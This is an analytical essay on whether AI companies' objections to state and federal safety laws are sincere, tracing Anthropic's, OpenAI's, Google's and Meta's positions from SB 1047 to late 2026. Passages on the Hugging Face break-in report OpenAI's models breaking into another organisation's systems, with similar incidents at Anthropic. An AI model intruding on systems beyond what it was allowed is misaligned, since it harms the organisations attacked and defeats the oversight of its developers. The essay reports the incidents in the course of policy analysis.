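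Now suppose that half of the critics and a tenth of the opponents offer legislative text and then support the amended bill. That leaves 300 critics and 95 opponents, so a company that does both has about a 76% chance of being a critic.

| What the company has done | Critics remaining | Opponents remaining | Chance that it is a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Objected to licensing | 600 | 950 | 39% |
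| Objected, offered text and supported the amended bill | 300 | 95 | 76% |
| Objected, but did not offer text and then support the bill | 300 | 855 | 26% |

If a company does not both offer text and support the bill, the estimate falls only from 39% to 26%, because half of the critics in the example don't do both either. Doing both is strong evidence that a company objects to the design, but not doing both is weaker evidence that it opposes any rule.

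The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who began by thinking that a quarter of companies were critics would finish at 51% on the same evidence, and someone who began at three-quarters would finish at about 90%. They would still disagree, but the evidence would have raised both estimates.

The arithmetic is easy to misuse because pieces of evidence are often not independent. For example, a company that has offered text is more likely to support the amended bill. Suppose that 60% of the objecting critics offer text, and five in six of those go on to support the bill. Among opponents, 30% offer text, and one in three of those support the bill. The shares that do both are the same 0.5 and 0.1. Offering text doubles the odds that the company is a critic, and supporting the bill multiplies them by another 2.5, for a combined factor of five. An analyst who counted a factor of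 five for each step would multiply the odds by 25 and put the chance that the company is a critic at 94%.

Even an opponent of any rule can produce all the favourable evidence when a bill is almost certain to pass. It then has reason to offer text and back the result, because it will have to live with the law. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, described that situation to Bordelon, saying that California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate whatever happened and the open question was what kind of rules they would choose. If such conditions raised the opponents' figure from 0.1 to 0.4, then 380 opponents would do what 300 critics did, and the estimate would fall from 76% to 44%. The same policy team may also write the objection, the draft and the endorsement as one campaign, in which case the three documents are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

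The example also assumes that a company either objects to a rule's design or opposes any rule. A company may object only to the design of a licensing rule but oppose strict liability in any form, and its position can change after an incident or a change of chief executive. An estimate therefore applies to one company, one kind of rule and one period.

### OpenAI's letter of August 2024

The forum objection is the hardest case for these tests, because an objector can make it without commenting on the bill's contents. OpenAI made it on 21 August 2024, six days after Wiener had announced his amendments to SB 1047. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the company supported the aim of making sure frontier models are safe, but that their implications for national security and competitiveness required federal regulation. OpenAI (2024) gave several reasons:

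- Biological, chemical and nuclear risks are matters for federal agencies, which have the expertise and deal with other countries.
- If states compete with Washington for the few people who understand these risks, both will be short of staff.
- The balance between open and closed models is tied up with export controls and investment rules, which are federal.
- A patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and might drive engineers and companies out of California.

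Kwon left the states a role in matters such as bias in hiring, deepfakes, data centres and power plants.

Lawmakers raised the objection too. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for AI, had sent Wiener her objections two weeks earlier, in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Eight members of Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill, according to Fortune (2024). Lofgren represents part of Silicon Valley, so she was not entirely disinterested, but she could still have sincerely thought that her own committee was the right place for the issue.

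The weak point in Kwon's letter is the federal alternative. He referred to a series of bills in Congress "to regulate frontier AI models" and named three that OpenAI supported. By his description, one gave congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, the testing office that later became CAISI, another widened access to research computing, and the third paid for AI education. Nothing he described in them would have required a developer to do anything about safety. He also praised President Biden's executive order on AI, which directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on the largest training runs. Trump revoked that order the January after Kwon's letter (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

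### Wiener's reply

Wiener answered the same day. The text of Scott Wiener's office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) makes four points:

- OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, and had itself repeatedly promised to run the safety evaluations that the bill would require.
- He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue, but Congress had not done so and he doubted that it would. On OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its data privacy law, and Californians would have had no protection.
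- Testing models for catastrophic risks could only help national security. A retired Air Force general and a former assistant secretary of defense had endorsed the bill.
- Leaving California would not help a company, because the bill applied to anyone doing business there.

Wiener was nearly right about the provisions. Kwon objected to state officials enforcing rules on biological and nuclear risks, but he did not argue that any duty on developers was unreasonable. Wiener went too far in taking that silence as agreement. A company may hold back its other objections because it thinks one is enough, or because the others would be unpopular.

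His answer about companies leaving is sound for those that move their offices. But OpenAI had quoted Lofgren's warning that companies might also "simply not release models in California", which would let them avoid a state law. Few would give up such a large market to avoid a duty of reasonable care, though some have delayed products in Europe for legal reasons.

The privacy example is Wiener's best point, because Congress still has not passed a general privacy law. A company that had persuaded California in 2018 to wait for Washington would have gained several years without rules. Kwon wrote that the federal government is the main regulator of the telephone and the internet, and should be the main regulator of AI too. But it did not take over those industries by asking the states to wait while it had no rules, and state commissions regulated local telephone service for most of the last century.

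### The push for preemption

Over the next two years, the argument moved from whether California should act to whether Congress should stop states from acting. On 13 March 2025, Lehane (2025) sent the White House OpenAI's proposals for a national AI plan. They would protect a company from state rules on frontier model security if it voluntarily let the federal government review its models (Insurance Journal, 2025). Lehane said the attraction for companies was that "you don't have to go through the state stuff". OpenAI wanted the federal partnership to be "purely voluntary", according to SiliconANGLE. The Verge Today noted that federal law often displaces state law, but there was effectively no federal law to do so here. A bill to establish the AI Safety Institute in law, of the kind OpenAI had endorsed in 2024, had failed.

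In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) made Newsom a more modest request, that California treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI or had signed the European code of practice. The European code is tied to a law that binds developers, whereas an agreement with CAISI was voluntary. The interviewer in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* called it "a funny thing to say to a state governor" that AI companies should have to meet only federal standards. Wiener said he had no faith in Washington to pass a meaningful safety law.

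Congress and the administration also tried to restrain the states directly. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove on 1 July 2025. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that some state AI laws are void because they conflict with federal rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

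Legal pressure can weaken a state law before any court rules on it. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that relies on notices to the public. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado's act mainly concerned unfair decisions about people in areas such as jobs and loans, not catastrophes, but the same pressure would work on either kind of law.

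From the summer of 2026 onward, proposals to preempt state laws offered federal duties in exchange. In its June blueprint, OpenAI asked Congress to build on the California, New York and Illinois laws, with evaluations, audits, incident reports and no blanket safe harbours, and in return to preempt state laws on frontier safety. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thezvi thought this could be the minimum deal worth making if the details were good. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

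| Proposal | What state law would lose | Binding federal duty in its place |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's letter, August 2024 | SB 1047 | None in the bills it named |
| OpenAI's plan, March 2025 | Rules on frontier model security, for companies that volunteer for review | None |
| Ban in the Senate's budget bill, 2025 | AI laws, for ten years | None |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Laws on frontier safety | Evaluations, audits, incident reports and security |
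| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | New duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Yes, in the same three areas and others |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Rules in the same three areas | Yes, with suspension only by a judge |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Yes |

### When "not this government" means "not now"

One test of a forum objection is whether any government would still have a binding rule on the same danger if the objector immediately got exactly what it asks for. If so, the argument is about who should regulate; otherwise, the objection postpones regulation, whatever the objector intended. OpenAI's March 2025 plan would have postponed it. California and New York had not yet passed their laws, so companies that volunteered for federal review would have been exempt from state rules before those rules existed, and could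 have stopped volunteering later.

The August 2024 letter is a closer case, because a sincere believer in federal regulation could have written it. Such a person might reasonably think a bad state law worse than none for a year or two, especially if it drew scarce experts away from Washington. But a company that sincerely objects only to regulation by states can easily show good faith by asking for a clause under which the state law lapses once a federal law of equal strength takes effect. That would prevent lasting duplication without leaving a gap in the meantime. Kwon did not ask for one. Anthropic's June 2026 framework follows that order, since Anthropic wanted states to keep "full authority to legislate" until Congress passed a strong law.

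A company that objects to a state law because it wants a federal one can also be judged by what it does while it waits. OpenAI says it supported the later laws in California, New York and Illinois, although the national security argument against SB 1047 applies equally to them, since they also cover biological weapons. In July 2026 OpenAI still wanted limits on the states. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states should not make national security decisions for the whole country or conduct highly technical reviews. By September, Lehane was urging states to "fill the vacuum" until Congress acted, almost exactly as Wiener had argued two years earlier.

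OpenAI's change of position has at least two possible explanations. Lehane attributed the company's support for bills it had not endorsed before to the recent jump in capabilities, and Congress's long inaction would be another honest reason. But the newer state laws are also lighter, since they lack SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. If that difference explains the change, the objection in 2024 was partly about the strength of the rule, and the question of which government should regulate was the more presentable reason. Harmonised rules are easier to obey, but they can also be weak. Bordelon reports that Lehane modelled his state campaign on the technology industry's success with data privacy, where lobbyists secured nearly identical state laws that privacy advocates regard as giveaways.

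The length of a preemption also matters. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, complained about the three-year term in the federal bill, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". Three years before he spoke, nobody had introduced SB 1047. A preemption that expires is still better than a permanent one, because Congress would have to return to the subject or let the states regulate again.

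The forum objection would be strongest if state laws conflicted with one another. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and its economist estimated that federal preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. Very few of those laws concern catastrophic risk, so the count is of little use in judging frontier safety rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the association, gave a better example of a conflict on the panel with Fiefia. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. The three state laws on frontier safety do not conflict in this way on incident reporting, because a company that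 meets the shortest deadline meets them all.

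## The records of Anthropic and OpenAI, with Google and Meta for comparison

Anthropic and OpenAI both now ask Congress for binding safety rules, but in August 2024, when California's legislature was about to pass SB 1047, neither asked Governor Newsom to sign it. They changed their positions at different times and through different steps.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | – | Altman proposes a licensing agency to the Senate |
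| July and August 2024 | Offers to support SB 1047 if California makes all its changes; after some of them, says the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs | Opposes SB 1047 and asks for federal rules |
| March to May 2025 | – | Proposes voluntary federal review in return for protection from state rules; Altman calls prior approval "disastrous" |
| August and September 2025 | Endorses SB 53 | Asks California to accept federal or European commitments in place of state duties |
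| February 2026 | Drops its pledge to pause | – |
| May and June 2026 | Proposes mandatory testing and a power to block models | Supports Illinois SB 315; Altman asks for more testing without approval |
| August and September 2026 | Amodei calls for slower development | Asks California to strengthen SB 53, and Congress for mandatory rules |
| October 2026 | Shows lawmakers a narrower draft bill | – |
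| November 2026 | Sells shares to the public; Amodei asks for a stricter law | Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman propose limits that AI companies would agree among themselves |

### Anthropic and SB 1047

In July 2024, Anthropic sent California a list of sections of the bill to delete or rewrite, so it clearly offered a binding alternative in legislative language. It is harder to say whether Anthropic backed the bill once the drafters had made the changes it asked for, because they made only about half of them.

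Anthropic told Newsom on 21 August that companies like itself could probably comply with the amended bill, and that the amendments had greatly reduced its early worries that the bill would hinder innovation. It still disliked the identity checks on cloud customers, the short deadline for reporting incidents and the broad whistleblower protections, but thought these burdens manageable if officials used their powers sensibly.

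Someone who trusts Anthropic can point out that it had promised support only for the full list. It also told Newsom that the bill would probably do more good than harm, while much of the technology industry was pressing him for a veto. A sceptic can answer that a company with that opinion would normally ask him to sign, and that by stopping at "likely" Anthropic avoided blame from either side, whatever he did.

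The same letter's paragraph about Congress is better evidence. Amodei, who signed the letter for Anthropic, agreed that in theory the federal government might handle national security risks best, but he feared that Congress would not act in time. He added that California could draw on the guidance that federal experts were expected to write. OpenAI made its case for federal rules to Wiener on the same day. An opponent of any rule would have had little reason to give up a respectable argument that a leading rival was using.

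### The forecast and the June 2026 proposal

Amodei also wrote in August 2024 that a prescriptive law could make more sense once best practice was better established, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years". In June 2026, 22 months later, he asked for mandatory testing by outsiders and for the government to have the power to block models.

Amodei kept only roughly to his timetable. It was a forecast, not a promise, and he justified the June proposal by the danger rather than by any agreement on best practice. The proposal was also only partly prescriptive, since developers would have to undergo tests in four areas of risk but no statute would set the test questions. Still, he asked for binding rules slightly early when he could have let the date pass without comment. The evidence he cited, chiefly what Claude Mythos Preview could do to computer systems, was new and came from his own company's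 product. Evidence explains this shift better than politics does, because Washington was not asking for such a law. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that the ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration there.

That last fact also supports the sceptic's view, because a company can safely ask for a strict law that nobody is about to pass and still get credit for it. The suspicion would be stronger if Anthropic had asked for less as a law became more likely. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, which they take over in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, noted that they could push a bill through, though the White House might receive it coldly. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei asked for more than he had in his June proposal, including a power to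 stop training.

A strict law was still far from certain. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote for the conservative *National Review* that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". So the test will stay half complete until a strict bill is close to passing and Anthropic has to support or oppose it.

### The narrower bill in between

The October draft bill, which Anthropic showed to lawmakers privately, would have let the government block a model only through a judge and only for an imminent danger. That does not fit a pattern of Anthropic steadily asking for more regulation.

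A favourable interpretation is that Anthropic tailored its request to the Congress then sitting. Republicans controlled both chambers, the president had dismissed calls for regulation, and a limited law passed in 2026 might have been worth more than a better one that failed. Lutnick's suspension of Fable 5 had also given Anthropic an honest reason to want a judge involved. An unfavourable interpretation is that the private draft shows what Anthropic would accept, and the public essays show how it wanted to be seen.

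After the election, the November essay reversed the October draft's position on state law. Politics probably explains much of the difference between the two, but it does not explain all of it. Amodei had already argued in his September essay that governments and industry should together govern the pace of AI, as he recalled in the sequel. He called the November proposals an "early outline". The October draft will look like a tactical compromise if Anthropic turns the outline into a bill and lobbies for it, but the sceptics will have been right if its lobbyists keep handing out the October text.

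### The pause pledge and the share offering

Anthropic had promised in its voluntary safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 no longer committed the company to pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor.

This weakens the argument Anthropic made in 2024 that companies should write their own safety plans and the state should mostly judge the results. If a company can soften its plan under competitive pressure, the plan protects the public least when the danger is greatest. But the change is also consistent with the view that one company's pause achieves little if its rivals carry on, so the duty should bind everyone. Earlier the same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation, so it was funding a campaign for binding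 rules while withdrawing a promise of its own. The case against Anthropic would be much stronger if it had withdrawn the promise and then argued against such rules.

Anthropic's conduct in November was mixed. It released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, before its shares began trading on 19 November. Before the listing, it also repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. Less than two weeks after the listing, Amodei announced that the company had put off the early training of its next model until January. Lotz reported that he called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay.

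A delay is stronger evidence than an essay because the company gives something up. How much Anthropic gave up is hard to judge, since it kept selling the models it had just released and nobody outside the company knows when it would otherwise have been ready to train the next one. The share price rose 5% on the day of the announcement, after an unsettled first week. One day's trading proves little, but investors clearly did not treat the delay as a disaster.

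In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei defended Anthropic's wider strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a successful and careful company pushes its competitors to copy its precautions. He acknowledged that this works better for the leading company, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. thezvi objects that Anthropic's race to the front leads others to race too, and that Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company. The theory can justify releasing almost any model, because a developer that stops competing loses its influence. Anthropic therefore needs commitments with fixed terms more than most companies do, and the pause pledge was one.

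### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, arguing that it was frightening people into rules that would hurt start-ups. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said something similar about AI companies in general on 15 September 2026. Companies had begun to discuss working together on safety, which might require an exemption from competition law. Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of any request for one and that the companies were "asking for barriers to entry", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

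Ferguson is not neutral, since his commission had proposed two months earlier to treat some state AI laws as void. But he had good reason to be wary. If the leading companies agree to slow down together, none loses customers to the others, and such an agreement can be good for safety and also resemble a cartel. His remark applies more to agreements among companies than to laws, which a legislature can write to exempt newcomers. Lehane said the same day that OpenAI didn't need an exemption to work with Anthropic and Google on safety.

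Anthropic's proposals fit the charge in some ways and contradict it in others. The thresholds exempt start-ups, but a company rich enough to challenge the leaders would have to pay for evaluators, security and reports, most of which Anthropic already has. Anthropic had also started using embedded evaluators and internal risk assessments before Amodei asked for a law requiring them of everyone, so that requirement would cost Anthropic little and its slower rivals more.

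The waiting period is different, because Amodei asked Congress for 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times the 14 days that Anthropic is testing on itself. The wait would also hurt the leading company most. If Anthropic had a three-month lead with a much better model, the wait would use up between two-thirds and nearly all of it. A company trying to protect its position probably wouldn't design this rule. However, Anthropic could still sell the new model during the wait, and its rivals would later face the same wait.

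Export controls are the closest available example of a rule that would bind mainly Anthropic's rivals. In his June essay, Amodei recalled that he held back from binding rules on developers while the exact form of AI's risks was still unclear, but supported limits on selling advanced chips to China. These positions are consistent, because he objected to safety rules on the grounds that nobody knew which precautions worked, and a government can refuse to sell chips without knowing that. The limits cost Anthropic almost nothing and handicap its Chinese competitors, but this doesn't show that its objection to safety rules was insincere, only that it found the policy that burdened it less easier to support.

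Anthropic's best answer to the charge is that it lobbied against SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have shielded Anthropic as well as OpenAI from lawsuits over the largest disasters.

### Altman's changes of position

In his written testimony in May 2023, Altman asked the government to "consider" licensing. He was more definite in person, telling senators that he would create an agency to grant and revoke licences for AI work above a certain level of capability, and that he would require independent audits.

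On 8 May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how much harm a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would do to America's chances in the AI race. Altman replied that it would be "disastrous". The question was loaded, and he could have given the same answer while still supporting a light form of licensing. His position became clear in June 2026, when he sent a message to Congress urging members to reject any requirement for federal approval before release.

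Politics is a much better explanation for the change between 2023 and 2025 than evidence or incidents. Models had become more capable in those two years, and nobody had shown that the dangers Altman described in 2023 were imaginary. But Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. That March, Axios (2025) observed that the leading companies had gone from begging for regulation to talking about growth and beating China. Lehane told its reporter that the administration was focused on economic competitiveness.

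OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, when Biden was still president, so its support for binding rules had weakened before the election. DeepSeek had also shown at the end of 2024 that a Chinese company could match a leading American open model with far less computing power. Someone who sincerely feared losing the race would have had a new reason to worry about delay, and prior approval is the kind of rule that delays releases most. That would explain why Altman dropped licensing, but not why OpenAI proposed a purely voluntary federal programme the same spring, since a mandatory audit need not delay a release.

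### Whether OpenAI supported SB 53

Lehane wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI "has supported" California's SB 53, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, described it as a law the company had opposed. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* also reports that OpenAI opposed SB 53, but it dates the opposition to 2024, before SB 53 existed, and probably refers to SB 1047.

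The best evidence is OpenAI's public letter to Newsom in August 2025, sent while the legislature was considering the bill. OpenAI warned against a patchwork of state rules and compared the possible result to California's environmental review law, which it blamed for making housing much harder to build. It wanted California to accept two credentials, a federal testing agreement and a signature on the European code. OpenAI already had both, so it would have satisfied the state without doing anything new.

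In OpenAI's favour, the European code requires more than SB 53 in some respects, including outside evaluation, so a company that signs it does not escape regulation. But under OpenAI's proposal, the voluntary federal agreement alone would also have been enough to excuse a company from the bill's duties. A company that asks to be excused from a bill's duties is not supporting the bill, even if it never says it opposes it. OpenAI supported the law after it passed, and by June 2026 its *Public policy agenda* encouraged other states to align with SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315.

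### After the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 in May 2026, two months before its models broke into Hugging Face, so the incident cannot have caused its new support for state laws. The more likely cause is political, since Congress was deadlocked and Lehane expected the large states to regulate whatever happened. Still, by endorsing the bill OpenAI accepted outside audits, which the other two laws don't require. Bordelon reports that even Nathan Calvin, who had campaigned for SB 1047, was pleasantly surprised.

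The incident does explain what OpenAI did in August. It asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to get past another organisation's security. Lehane later added a duty to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose systems a model had broken into. His wording specified the triggering conduct, the type of damage and the recipient, which is close to what a statute would need. OpenAI was asking the state to regulate accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which SB 53 might not have required it to report.

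Sceptics can reply that OpenAI gave up little by making the request. It had already expanded its monitoring after the break-in, and a company that has had an embarrassing incident benefits if the law makes its rivals disclose theirs. Stanciuc argued more broadly that the September proposals would require little new work from the largest laboratories, which already do everything on the list, while a smaller company might have to hire a whole team to comply. This criticism is fair for monitoring and evaluation gates, though Lehane asked for the rules to cover only a handful of wealthy laboratories, which would exempt smaller companies.

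The four California bills that OpenAI endorsed in September also demanded little from it. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) sets out what each requires:

- SB 813 has a state agency write criteria for approving independent evaluators, but does not oblige developers to hire them.
- AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors, and audits that the law covers must use registered auditors from 2029.
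- AB 1864 regulates companies that make synthetic genes and the equipment for making them.
- SB 1119 requires operators of companion chatbots to assess risks to children and undergo independent audits.

Only the last places a substantial direct duty on a company like OpenAI, and it has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The other three are worth having because they help build a system of outside checks that a stronger law could use later. But OpenAI's support for them is weak evidence that it would accept expensive rules.

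Lehane attributed the endorsements to the "recent jump in capabilities", which is partly convincing. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, and NDTV connected the company's change of position to public alarm over the break-in and similar incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere. The incidents, new capabilities and public pressure all came within about eight weeks, and outsiders cannot separate their effects. Action by Congress cannot explain the change. In 2024 OpenAI had objected that Congress should make these rules, and in September 2026 Congress still had not.

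### How far the support goes

Lehane listed three laws that OpenAI had supported without qualification, but for frontier safety legislation in Massachusetts he claimed support only for the independent audits. Six days later he told reporters in Washington that OpenAI favoured the framework from Obernolte and Trahan, whose work led to the FRONTIER Act. He also favoured a Senate proposal from John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. "Whatever we can get through," he said.

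The remark could reflect a real willingness to accept a law that OpenAI did not write, or indifference to what the law contains. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model, whereas Altman had asked in June for testing with no power to block. OpenAI's support for a framework leaves unclear whether it accepts that clause. It is much more firmly committed to audits, the part of Altman's 2023 proposal that has survived.

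OpenAI's own proposals have been less exact than Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that OpenAI's June blueprint used "severe risk" to determine the duties on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability, but didn't define the term. The blueprint also left the Commerce Department's testing office to develop test methods for several dangers later, with the companies it was measuring. With these gaps, a company can endorse the blueprint without knowing, or revealing, how much it has agreed to. The institute compared the blueprint with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

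Lehane went further on 4 November, in an essay on the 2028 election. He called for enforceable standards, public oversight and mechanisms to restrict or shut down dangerous systems, according to *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* (Jolyen, 2026). If he meant that the government should hold this last power, OpenAI had gone beyond the position Altman took in June. The essay appeared the day after the Democrats' victory, so politics is an obvious explanation, though Lehane had probably begun writing it before the result. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, questioned the sincerity of the safety proposals because OpenAI had opposed SB 1047.

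### The essay of 30 November

Altman and OpenAI's president, Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, a few hours after Amodei's essay. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become compared with people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control.

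*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The companies would agree on the limits among themselves, with no specific role for governments, whereas Amodei had just asked for a law. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* identifies this as the main difference between the OpenAI and Amodei essays.

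OpenAI suggested measuring progress mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that the scores are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from reasoning step by step. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore miss much of what makes recent models more capable, and OpenAI proposed combining it with other tests. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. Amodei welcomed the use of perplexity as a step towards a common measure.

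The essay is a weaker regulatory proposal than the one Lehane made in September, but a stronger statement of belief. Altman wrote that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, and people who fake a position for advantage don't often point out how badly it suits them. Lehane had said in September that industry standards should complement federal law, not replace it, so the two documents are compatible. OpenAI had also made some sacrifice before publishing, by pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September. The essay uses that pause to argue for shared rules, since a company that stops alone cannot know whether the others have stopped. That argument supports a law better than an agreement, because any participant can leave an agreement.

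### Brockman's money

Brockman has personally given money to Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns against state AI rules. Stan (2026, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*) contrasts these donations with Lehane's policy of "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws that Congress later adopts nationwide. According to Stanciuc, the committee has pledged $5 million to the Florida governor's race. Florida is suing OpenAI, and its attorney general has proposed criminal penalties for AI companies and the power to suspend them from the state.

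The money is Brockman's, not the company's, and he may disagree with Lehane. The two positions are also compatible if OpenAI supports some state rules but not others, as Stanciuc noted. But Brockman is OpenAI's president, so a legislator who reads the company's letter supporting her bill and then faces advertisements he partly funded has good reason to doubt the letter. OpenAI could remove most of the doubt by saying publicly whether it agrees with the committee's campaign.

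### Google and Meta

It is unclear whether Google wants its proposed industry body to be compulsory, and therefore whether the company has offered a binding alternative. Google signed the European code of practice despite its reservations, as a design critic would, but signing carried little risk because the Commission could not yet impose fines.

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supports a standards body and a slower pace of AI development, positions that may go further than his parent company's policy.

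Meta's offers, such as lending staff to government testers, have been voluntary, and Zuckerberg was reportedly among those who urged Trump to drop the voluntary 90-day review. If he objects to a review that companies can refuse, he seems unlikely to welcome a compulsory one, although he may have objected to its length. Meta also refused to sign the European code and did not suggest a version it would sign. In 2025 it set up its own political committees to support state candidates who favour lighter AI rules. This spending matches its public statements, so Meta is being open about its position, which looks closer to blanket opposition than those of the other three companies.

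Google and Meta belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which argues for a single set of national rules. A trade association speaks for all its members, so outsiders cannot tell which members asked for or disagreed with a particular argument.

### Results of the six tests

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a binding alternative in legislative language | Yes, in 2024 and 2026 | Partly, since August 2026 | A plan, but perhaps not a binding one | No, on the European code |
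| Backs a bill after amendments | Unclear on SB 1047; yes on later state laws | Yes on SB 315; too late to matter on two California bills | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| States a reversal condition and honours it | Gave a rough date and kept it, for a different reason | Wanted Congress to act first, then backed state laws without it | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Objects equally when rivals would pay | No clear case | No clear case | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
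| Prefers a rule that costs it something | Yes, the 60 to 90 day wait; the rest costs little | Yearly audits; the rest costs little | Some, through fees and audits | No rule to judge |
| Lobbying and spending match its letters | Mostly, except for the October draft | The company's mostly do since May 2026; its president's donations do not | Cannot tell | Yes, in favour of lighter rules |

Anthropic has the best record of the four companies compared here, and its weakest point is its private October draft. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), though hostile, acknowledged that Amodei's November proposal was more detailed and set more explicit limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. It also quoted Representative Greg Casar, who thinks slowing down is not enough and wants to ban superintelligence outright. All four companies compared here fail by his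 standard, because none has accepted a law that would stop it from building the technology.

OpenAI's results depend heavily on when the tests are run. Someone running the same tests in May 2025 would have found that OpenAI had made no binding proposal and had helped to strengthen no bill, and that its chief executive had abandoned his own idea. Most of the favourable evidence comes from May to November 2026, when several large states were regulating anyway and the company was recovering from a serious accident.

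There is almost no evidence on whether any of the four companies objects equally to rules that would burden its rivals instead, because legislators seldom write a safety rule that binds only one company's competitors. The closest case is Anthropic's proposal for a low compute threshold, which would add more duties for Meta than for Anthropic. If Congress takes up a bill that treats published weights more strictly, the positions Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta take on it will be better evidence of their motives than another essay would.
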